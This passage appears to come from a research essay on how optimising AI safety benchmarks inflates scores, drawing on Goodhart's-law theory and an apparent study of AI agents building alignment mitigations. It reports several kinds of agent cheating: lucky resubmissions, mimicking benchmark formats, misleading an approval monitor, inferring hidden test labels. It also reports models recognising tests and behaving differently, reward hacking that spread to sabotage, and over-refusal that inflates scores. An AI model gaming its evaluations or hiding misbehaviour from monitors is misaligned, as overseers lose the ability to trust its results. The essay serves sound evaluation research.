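The search was still worthwhile, because a candidate picked at random would have an expected true effect of zero. But a developer who reported 3.75 would be claiming twice the real benefit. Testing more candidates increases both the expected true effect of the chosen mitigation and the amount by which its score overstates that effect. The expected score and true effect would be 2.18 and 1.09 with ten candidates, and 4.58 and 2.29 with 1,000.

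A fresh test corrects the estimate. The winner's second score is its true effect plus new noise, which has an expected value of zero because it played no part in the selection. The expected second score is therefore 1.87. A single retest will still be off by a random amount, which the developer can reduce by using more prompts.

The retest has to replace every source of error. Suppose half the noise variance comes from the choice of prompts and the other half from a judge that always overrates certain styles of refusal. With new prompts and the same judge, the winner's expected score is 3.75 × 1.5 / 2, or about 2.81, which is still 50% too high. A smaller bias also returns if the developer retests ten finalists and reports the best one.

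*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional error as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In this example, the correction is to multiply the score by the ratio in the formula. That ratio has the same form as the G coefficient from generalisability theory, with mitigations in place of models. If the ratio were 0.25, a developer should expect the winner to lose three quarters of its lead over the average candidate on a fresh test.

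The noise may also depend on the true effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the analysis to that case, where the ratio becomes:

(var(G) + cov) / (var(G) + var(noise) + 2 × cov)

Here cov is the covariance between the true effect and the noise. If var(G) is 1 and var(noise) is 0.5, the ratio is 0.67 when cov is 0, 0.61 when it is 0.4, and 0.86 when it is −0.4. The covariance could be negative if the best mitigations produced refusals with explanations, because a crude judge may count these as failures and so underrate those mitigations.

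### When more searching stops helping

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a normal distribution, but much more common when the distribution is heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, an exceptional score is more likely to come from one huge error than from an exceptional mitigation.

Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the grading program and gets a perfect score, which no other candidate reaches. Everything else is as before. The table shows the winner's expected true effect.

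| Candidates tested | No fault | Fault unrelated to true effect | Fault with a true effect of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 150 | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −1.05 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 | −2.96 |

With 150 candidates, there is a 14% chance that at least one triggers the fault. With 5,000 it is over 99%, so the search almost always selects a candidate that triggers it. If the fault is unrelated to the true effect, the developer might as well have picked a candidate at random. The last column applies to faults that come with real damage, such as when training makes a model return blank answers and the program counts them as refusals. These scores have a ceiling, so they are not strictly heavy-tailed, but rare, large errors have the same consequence.

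Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They considered keeping only the options whose measured value exceeds a rising threshold. If the measurement error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the expected true value of the options kept eventually falls back to the average across all options. If the error's tail is light enough, as with normal noise, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising.

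El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, traced what happens before that limit. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution), selection first raises the goal and then sharply lowers it again. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be under heavy-tailed error, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal:

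smallest safe share to keep = √(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49% or so of candidates. At 0.99, the limit is 14%. Keeping only the best of 150 would require a correlation of about 0.99998. In the earlier example with normal noise, selection kept helping even though the correlation was only 0.71. A high correlation between a benchmark and real safety should therefore not reassure a developer much unless they also know how large the rare errors can be.

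Heavy tails can also help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if the true effects have a heavier tail than the errors, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the top of the range. That might apply if a few mitigations worked far better than all the rest.

When a measure's errors are related to the true effects, optimising for the measure can leave the goal below its starting level. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany small true effects, and strong selection on the measure pushes the expected value of the goal towards its minimum.

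Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of which kind of error to expect by examining two open reward models. They used one to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the other to score both random sequences and 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and an automated search for inputs with extreme rewards found only modest gains. However, they expect real errors not to be independent of true value, and they tested only small models that are now old. A developer can run a similar check by plotting the scores of all the candidates and reading any answers that score far above the rest.

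The position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful, and concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation. A milder precaution may be enough in a search for mitigations. The developer can periodically score the leading candidates on a separate measure and stop when those scores no longer rise. This detects the turning point only after the search has passed it, but an overoptimised candidate does little damage if it is never deployed.

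### Outcomes that nobody measures

Even a measure with no error can mislead if it leaves something out. Economists studied this problem in workplaces long before AI developers encountered it.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, finds effort costly and dislikes risk. The employer sees only noisy signals of the effort and pays a wage that rises in proportion to them. In the version behind many of the paper's results, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others.

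Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. A fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of part of the work. Critics of paying teachers by test results had already made this argument informally, fearing that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students answers to a statewide test.

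Their other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI developer could ask one team to lower the attack success rate and pay a separate team a fixed salary to look for new kinds of failure.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the proxy depends on only some of the attributes. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could take more from it to improve the proxy.

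This need not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore proved a stronger result for worlds where pushing any attribute far enough becomes impossible or undesirable. In those worlds, the overall value eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement, weighting them equally, first raises the total to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. If it continues until revenue and engagement can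 rise no further, they reach 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to 0, and the total drops to 14.1. A developer who checked the total only during the early rise would find nothing wrong.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask theory to AI models. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers fewer of them, that the model responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited resources. (A further assumption concerns models with tools.) They also assume that the model behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of outcomes, with these weights:

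weight of an evaluated outcome = λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true importance

weight of any other outcome = (1 − λ) × true importance

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the model's behaviour. From this, Wang and Huang prove that every unevaluated outcome that would otherwise get some effort gets less than would be best.

For example, suppose there are four equally important outcomes, and the quality of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation rewards one outcome in line with its importance, that outcome gets 57% of the effort and the others get 14% each, when 25% each would be best.

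Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural result that no alignment method can remove. However, they compare effort with the ideal allocation, not with the untreated model, so a mitigation could improve all the neglected outcomes and still leave them short of their ideal level. Their model also assumes that effort on one outcome does not improve the others. They accept that spillovers would weaken the effect, and safety training may well have some. For example, practice at refusing single requests may also help in long conversations.

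### Does a composite resist gaming?

Neglecting any outcome included in a composite index lowers the score. Extending the example to four outcomes shows how much this protects each outcome. Effort across the four adds up to 1, and total quality is the sum of their qualities.

| Measure | Effort on each included outcome | Effort on each excluded outcome | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 57% | 14% | 1.89 |
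| Index of three, full reward for each | 31% | 8% | 1.94 |
| Index of three, one reward split equally | 28% | 16% | 1.99 |
| Ideal allocation | 25% | – | 2.00 |

Both indices beat the single outcome overall. But if the index adds new rewards without reducing the old one, the excluded outcome gets even less effort than before. (The version with a split reward also contradicts one of Wang and Huang's corollaries, that an evaluated outcome gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its importance. Here the reward is a third of the importance, and the outcome still gets too much.)

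Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender shows a similar pattern. After complete optimisation, the total is 10 if the proxy includes one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Including more attributes reduces the loss, but the loss disappears only when the proxy includes all of them.

Combining measures can also reduce noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest, as an idea for future work, aggregating several proxies for the same goal. In the search among 150 candidates, averaging four equally noisy tests of the same effect would cut the noise variance to 0.25. The winner's expected true effect would rise from 1.87 to 2.37, and its expected score would fall to 2.96. If the errors on each pair of tests correlated at 0.5, perhaps because all four used the same judge, the expected true effect would rise only to 2.08. This calculation does not apply to an index that combines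 different outcomes, such as bias and jailbreak resistance.

The main weakness of an index is that people will look for the easiest ways to raise it. Suppose a team trying to raise an index can gain six points on a multiple-choice bias benchmark with one day of training on the question format, or one point on a multi-turn audit with 30 days of work. The benchmark yields 180 times as many points per day. Unless the audit has 180 times the weight, the team will start with the format training and turn to the audit only when the easy points run out. Since most indices let a gain on one component offset a loss on another, the benchmark gain could also hide a decline in the audit score.

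Wang and Huang argue that one overall score is especially weak because it gives the model only one dimension of feedback. This seems overstated, because their own formal model also combines the evaluated outcomes into a single weighted sum. Protection against gaming therefore depends on which outcomes affect the score and by how much.

### Hidden and rotating tests

Hiding the prompts or replacing them regularly works against memorisation, and against a company that blocks a list of known attacks, because developers can't train on prompts they have never seen. Ulurmak and Kurban cite LiveBench, a benchmark that draws its questions from recent sources so that they are less likely to be in models' training data.

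But keeping a test hidden doesn't stop selection from inflating scores. If a team submits 150 candidates to a hidden test and keeps the top scorer, the winner's expected score is still twice its expected true effect. The organisation running the test would have to limit the number of submissions or report only whether each candidate passed. Changing the prompts doesn't correct a judge's persistent errors either. It also makes old and new scores hard to compare, so the developer needs to run the untreated model on each new version of the test as well.

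Neither remedy helps with outcomes the test doesn't cover. The gap may be widest for agents (models that use tools). Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of tool pairs creates new ways to fail, and 10 tools form 45 pairs while 100 tools form 4,950. On that assumption, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of these failures that tests can cover falls towards zero.

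Rotating which outcomes are measured is more promising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a designer who keeps updating the proxy can guarantee steady improvement for a time, but only under demanding conditions. At each step, the proxy must include the attributes where a small gain adds the most value for the resources it uses. The system must change the world slowly compared with the rate of updates, and must not destroy resources without raising the proxy. If it can destroy resources this way, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed result.

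The designer also has to see the full state of the world, including the attributes outside the current proxy. For a mitigation, someone must monitor the outcomes that are not in this month's index. Rotation can let the developer optimise fewer outcomes at a time, but the developer still needs to observe all of them.

### Developers, automated researchers and trained models

The right defence also depends on who or what is optimising. Developers know the tests and have reasons to want good results. They can inflate their results deliberately, by training on the test prompts, or unintentionally, by trying versions until one looks good. To address both, developers can name the measure in advance and have people with no stake in the result repeat the test.

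Automated researchers, such as the AI agents that Chen and colleagues used, can try far more candidates than people can. This makes winners with exaggerated scores and rare grading faults a bigger problem, even if the agents follow their instructions honestly. The agents may also be able to read the grading code, so it is sensible to keep the final test and its grader out of their reach.

A model learns from its training signal and may never encounter the benchmark. But if the same judge rewards the model in training and grades the final test, the model can learn answers that suit that judge, even if nobody intends it. Using a different judge for the test reduces this risk, provided the two judges do not make the same mistakes.

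A capable model might also manipulate its evaluation, for instance by recognising when it is being tested and behaving differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside in 2022 because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a later report by METR, which tests advanced models, that describes models exploiting visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. They treat these as examples from particular set-ups that do not show how common the behaviour is.

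Wang and Huang conjecture, without proof, that above some level of capability a model gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving it. A weaker version, also unproved, does not require the model to act strategically. More capable models produce longer and more complicated work, so a fixed test may cover less of what could go wrong in it. A benchmark that gave good evidence about a mitigation on one model may therefore give weaker evidence on its successor, even if nobody has tried to game it.

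## Is it better to optimise several benchmarks than one?

A mitigation developed against a single benchmark may not improve results on other tests of the same harm. Optimising several benchmarks at once seems to help, although few experiments have compared the two approaches directly. The most detailed evidence comes from an August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 developed mitigations for ten alignment failures.

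### How the agents searched

The ten failures were sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each one, the researchers chose an open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve and a starting score between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark for that failure. This range ruled out saturated tests and tests the model might fail through lack of ability.

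Four agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating this loop:

1. Read the survey and everyone's earlier results, and choose a method.
2. Describe the method in a short paper, before any results exist.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or learn from a stronger model's answers.
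4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, and post the scores on a shared leaderboard.

The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising and the untreated model's scores on them, but they never saw the test questions. The leaderboard ranked methods by the geometric mean of headroom closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method failed to raise the score on even one benchmark, its index was zero.

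The researchers disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's results on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics or instruction-following. They then used a held-out benchmark that tested for the same failure in a new setting. The one for prompt injection, for example, tested the model as an agent with tools.

The last check was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios meant to provoke the failure and talked to the target for one, three or five turns. It also acted as the judge, rating the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The researchers had used the held-out score to choose among the leading methods, so they treated only Petri as a final test.

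### What the winning methods achieved

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the failure. On the held-out benchmarks, the top method on each leaderboard beat the untreated model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also beat the untreated models in almost every Petri comparison, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

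The capability results are less reassuring than Anthropic's summary, which describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten chosen methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. All ten passed the gate because, with 200 prompts, it could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. If training had no effect on instruction-following and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be roughly one in a thousand. The comparisons are not quite independent, since some failures shared a target model. Chen and colleagues accept that the gate rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

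The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human one for each failure. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could try about 150 methods with feedback.

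### Teams that optimised one benchmark

To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, the researchers ran a team on prompt injection with only one, Open Prompt Injection. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not optimised. The trained model had learned something about Open Prompt Injection's format, but very little about ignoring hidden instructions in general.

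A larger test on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, all working on the same small model, Phi-4-mini. The teams differed only in which benchmark they optimised. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453, of which 405 passed gates on capability and over-refusal. The first column of figures below gives the median agent's best result for each team. The other two columns compare the methods that passed the over-refusal gate with those that failed it, for the two benchmarks where the study reports this.

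| Benchmark optimised | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method | Methods that passed the over-refusal gate | Methods that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | – | – |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | 43.1% | 95.2% |

Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. The researchers tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimised. The average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with one score rising and two falling in each case.

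The last two columns show how easily a team could have raised its score by making the model refuse more. The gate required models to answer at least 58% of harmless requests, and the worst of the rejected models answered only 6%. Ranking the models by HarmBench alone would have placed many of the rejected ones above those that still answered ordinary questions.

These results are good evidence against optimising one benchmark, but weaker evidence about how much several benchmarks help, because the study has no closely matched comparison. The main jailbreak run had five agents instead of eight, and two of its three benchmarks were different sets of attacks from JailbreakBench. It is unclear whether that run had an over-refusal gate. The description of the main runs lists only the three capability tests, while the appendix on single benchmarks describes both gates as "unchanged". If the main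 run had no over-refusal gate, some of its success on held-out jailbreaks could have come from extra refusals.

A better experiment would give every team the same agents, time and gates, vary the number of benchmarks from one to four, and test every winner on the same unseen set. It would need several teams for each number of benchmarks, since some benchmarks may be better targets than others.

### The aggregation rule remains untested

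The study varied how many benchmarks the agents optimised, but it did not compare ways of combining the scores, which could matter a great deal. The prompt-injection winner closed 70.9%, 2.0% and −11.9% of the headroom on three benchmarks. A plain average would give it 20.3%, which looks like a moderate success, but the study's geometric mean would give it zero.

The weakest result also pulled the index down in a set of restricted runs on sycophancy. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), with any data they could build under the study's rules, closed 37.0% of the headroom on one benchmark and 1.1% on another, and their index was 4.5%. Agents that could use any training method closed 67.7% and 33.3% on the same two benchmarks, and their index was 26.4%. The first group would have appeared much less far behind under a plain average.

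The zero rule also has a drawback, because a method that greatly improves two benchmarks but leaves a third at its starting score gets the same index as a method that does nothing. A promising partial solution can therefore be missed on the leaderboard. To find out which rule leads to better mitigations, researchers would have to give matched teams the same benchmarks, score some teams by the average, some by the geometric mean and some by the minimum, and then audit the winning methods.

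### Did a higher index mean a better audit?

Chen and colleagues checked this for deception and prompt injection. They ranked every method that passed the capability gate and had an index above zero, picked four from different points in the ranking, and ran 100 three-turn Petri audits on each. Lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
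|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The median method achieved most of the winner's improvement. On prompt injection, it improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. On deception, the difference between them was well within the margin of error.

The lowest-ranked deception method must have improved every benchmark in the index, or its index would have been zero. Yet in the audit, the model trained with it was significantly more deceptive than the untreated model. So a small improvement on every benchmark is not enough to show that a mitigation works.

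The researchers leave three explanations open for the flattening above the median:

- The benchmarks may have a ceiling, beyond which higher scores no longer correspond to anything the audit measures.
- The models may be close to the safest behaviour they can reach, given their small size and 30 minutes of training.
- The audit score may improve steadily with the logarithm of the index, which would look like flattening on an ordinary scale.

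Selecting the best method could also contribute, since part of its lead over the median method is probably luck. On prompt injection, the audit scale leaves little room for improvement, because the median method already scores 2.5 and the lowest possible score is 1. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Another run gives a reason not to rely on the index alone. The researchers repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but let agents train only methods that a language-model judge rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the new winner had a higher index than the original winner but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untreated model. On power seeking, the new winner had about the same index as the original but was far safer in the audit.

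### Ten outcomes in one index

A method that reduces one failure may make another worse, and an index that measures only the first would not reveal this. The researchers therefore ran two searches, each lasting a week, that scored ten safety outcomes together on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents optimised Petri scores directly because one set of 548 conversations could cover all ten outcomes, while separate benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 tests for every trained model.

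The ordinary geometric mean no longer worked. The untreated models were already nearly safe on most of the outcomes, so a method could easily leave one of them unchanged and get an index of zero, however much it improved the rest. The researchers replaced it with a coverage-weighted geometric mean:

index = (k / 10) × (geometric mean of headroom closed on the k outcomes that improved)

If all ten outcomes improve by 20% of their headroom, the index is 0.20. If eight improve by 25% and two don't change, it is also 0.20. A method that solves one outcome completely and does nothing for the others gets only 0.10.

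Agents that optimise this formula could gain by leaving a difficult outcome alone. Suppose nine outcomes improve by 50% of their headroom and the tenth doesn't change, which gives an index of 0.45. If the tenth then improves by 1%, it enters the geometric mean and lowers the index to about 0.34. It would have to improve by more than 17% to raise the index above 0.45.

The index also treats an outcome that gets much worse the same as one that doesn't change, since it leaves both out of the mean. One of four extra gates therefore rejects any model that does significantly worse than the untreated one on any of the ten outcomes. Another rejects models that produce gibberish, which a judge would rate as harmless. The other two reject models that refuse more harmless requests or show more signs of recognising the test.

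Over-refusal was the main reason submissions were rejected. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the gates rejected 73 of 340 scored submissions, 69 of them at least partly for over-refusal. The best accepted submission scored 21.61 out of 100 on the index, while the best rejected one scored 48.02 and was safer on nine of the ten outcomes. On the larger model, over-refusal contributed to 84 of 90 rejections, and every rejected submission that outscored the winner had failed the over-refusal gate.

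By contrast, the ten safety outcomes rarely conflicted with one another. The gate against significant regressions rejected only two submissions in one run and none in the other. Safety as a whole traded off against helpfulness, consistent with the correlations across existing models. Even an index of ten safety outcomes can therefore omit the outcome most likely to suffer, which here was helpfulness. Both winners only just passed the over-refusal gate, so they might have failed a repeat audit.

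Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, scoring ten failures jointly. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best method had closed 65% of the headroom on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This makes it less likely that the approach works only on small models. However, all three of these runs optimised for Petri, so it was no longer an independent check as it had been in the main study.

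### Attempts to cheat

After the main runs, language-model monitors searched the agents' work and reasoning for cheating. They flagged 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%. Some attempts fell into more than one category:

| Type of attempt | Number |
|---|---|
| Resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Building training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Misleading the monitor that approved methods | 8 |

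Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the flagged methods was among the study's reported results.

The most common trick is to score the same method repeatedly and keep the best result. Using several benchmarks does not prevent this, because any noisy index will occasionally come out high. A developer could remove the incentive by averaging the scores instead.

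The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives some reason for caution, since it found that current research agents could not locate hacks well enough.

### What other automated researchers did

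In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents optimise a single measure. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, and were scored on the share of the performance gap they recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

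The agents developed their methods on a dataset of chat preferences. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried another leading method on a much larger production model, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the gain was small partly because of how they adapted the method.

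The agents also gamed the measure in ways nobody on the team had predicted. Some picked lucky random seeds, and some used the returned scores to work out hidden test labels. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

A held-out test did not always expose the shortcuts either. In mathematics, for example, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, which was also true in the harder test set. Wen and colleagues recommend optimising across several domains and datasets, then testing on entirely new ones. This agrees with the later study, but the two teams share members, so it is hardly independent support.

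Evidence from outside Anthropic is less direct. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to raise a small model's score on one capability benchmark. Agents sometimes beat the model's official version on a narrow target. One reached 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's version scored 67%. But Google had trained its version for general use, and the comparison doesn't show what the specialised model lost on other tasks. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model somebody else had already trained.

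Optimising one score does not always make unmeasured behaviour worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their own supporting software over many rounds, with versions selected using a single grade that did not measure reward hacking. On a separate family of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking still fell from 55% for the first version to 32% for a late one, compared with 39% for a version designed by people. The researchers could not identify which changes were responsible. The result also concerns the behaviour of research agents, not a mitigation for a chat model.

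Using more benchmarks gives little protection if they all rely on the same flawed judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a language-model judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain keywords. An automated optimiser added the same keyword-filled boilerplate to the start of every explanation, which raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving the explanations. The boilerplate would probably also have raised scores on other benchmarks that used that judge.

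### Can the evidence all be wrong together?

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against relying on this kind of research. It warns that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

Researchers can't safely test a powerful model where it could do serious damage, so they rely on proxies such as benchmarks, audits and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply. Experts may disagree about this, and their judgement may be systematically wrong. In many sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a developer may discover them only after releasing the model.

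Automation could also make errors harder to find. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. They produce more work than people can check carefully, and later systems may use arguments that people can't follow.

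Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Ten papers may support the same conclusion, but if they share an assumption, they can all be wrong at once. The same applies to benchmarks. Suppose a mitigation doesn't work and each of three tests has a 10% chance of passing it anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1%. If half of each test's error comes from one shared flaw that makes all three pass the mitigation together, the chance is about 5%, fifty times as high.

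This objection partly applies to Chen and colleagues' study. Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran the audits and looked for cheating, so they may share blind spots. But the benchmarks came from many different research groups, and some graded answers with fixed rules instead of a language model. An audit by people, or by a model from another company, would be more independent.

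Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate because the researchers specified the tests in advance, so the verdict doesn't depend on open-ended human judgement. In an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made this claim more strongly, writing that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version drops the word "objective" and removes "Reliably" from the title.

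The change is justified because people still had to choose the benchmarks. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark and judged whether it elicited the failure. Bowkis and colleagues would count this as a judgement that can go wrong unnoticed. Their objection applies most strongly to a claim that a model is safe to deploy, and less to the narrower claim that a method reduces sycophancy on several tests and in an audit, which other people can repeat.

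They expect the problem to grow if agents begin to design the measures as well as optimise them, because a flaw in a measure would then spread to all the research that uses it. People still seem to be needed for that work. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied agents that create benchmarks and found that human researchers remained pivotal, particularly in coming up with the ideas.

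## Can the model under test make the measure misleading?

Even when developers and their agents act in good faith, a mitigation can reduce measured misbehaviour without reducing misbehaviour in deployment. The model may learn to recognise tests and behave well in them. It may also learn to behave well only in settings that resemble its safety training, without recognising tests at all.

The effect of recognition depends on how often it happens. If a is the share of test cases that the model recognises, then:

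measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If a mitigation's only effect is to raise the share of tests the model recognises from 20% to 80%, measured misbehaviour falls from 8.2% to 2.8%. In real use, where nothing looks like a test to the model, the rate stays at 10%.

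Narrow training can produce a similar result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of chats and 20% of agentic tasks, and safety training on chats cuts these rates to 2% and 18%. An index that averages nine chat tests and one agentic test would fall from 20% to 3.6%. Adding more chat tests would bring the index closer to 2% and narrow its margin of error, but the model would still misbehave in 18% of agentic tasks. Adding tests doesn't help either if the model recognises them as tests just as often.

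### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a set of written principles against this and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. They then compared each model with its original version on 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

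After the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, and did so more after the training. The researchers therefore altered that reasoning to see whether it affected behaviour, and concluded that awareness of being tested might account for part of the improvement. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a later paper on how to study the inner workings of language models, summarises evidence that explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions and that removing it can increase them.

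To estimate how much of the measured improvement depends on the model's reasoning about being tested, a developer needs the rates of covert actions for the treated and untreated models, each with and without that reasoning. If removing it raised the treated o3's rate from 0.4% to 4% and left the untreated model's at 13%, the mitigation would still cut covert actions by 9 percentage points instead of 12.6, so about 70% of the measured improvement would remain. Removing the reasoning from the treated model alone would make the comparison unfair, since the untreated model also recognises some tests. A model that no longer writes that it is being tested may still behave as if it is.

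### Safety training that covers only chats

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) provides evidence that narrow training can have broader effects. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model information about reward hacks and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to hack, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage safety research.

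The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who measured only chats would have concluded that the mitigation worked. More varied safety training worked better, which suggests that the narrow range of prompts was at least partly responsible. The model could have behaved this way without recognizing that it was being tested.

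Chat and agentic results can also differ in released models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 on the company's standard harmlessness tests. But in agentic tests without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, so greater willingness to help may explain both agentic results.

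### Awareness that models do not state

Most figures on evaluation awareness come from searching a model's output for statements that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared such statements with internal signs of awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

To find an internal sign, they used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the model's internal activations on the two prompts to get a direction they could look for in other activations. They then tested whether this direction separated real user conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

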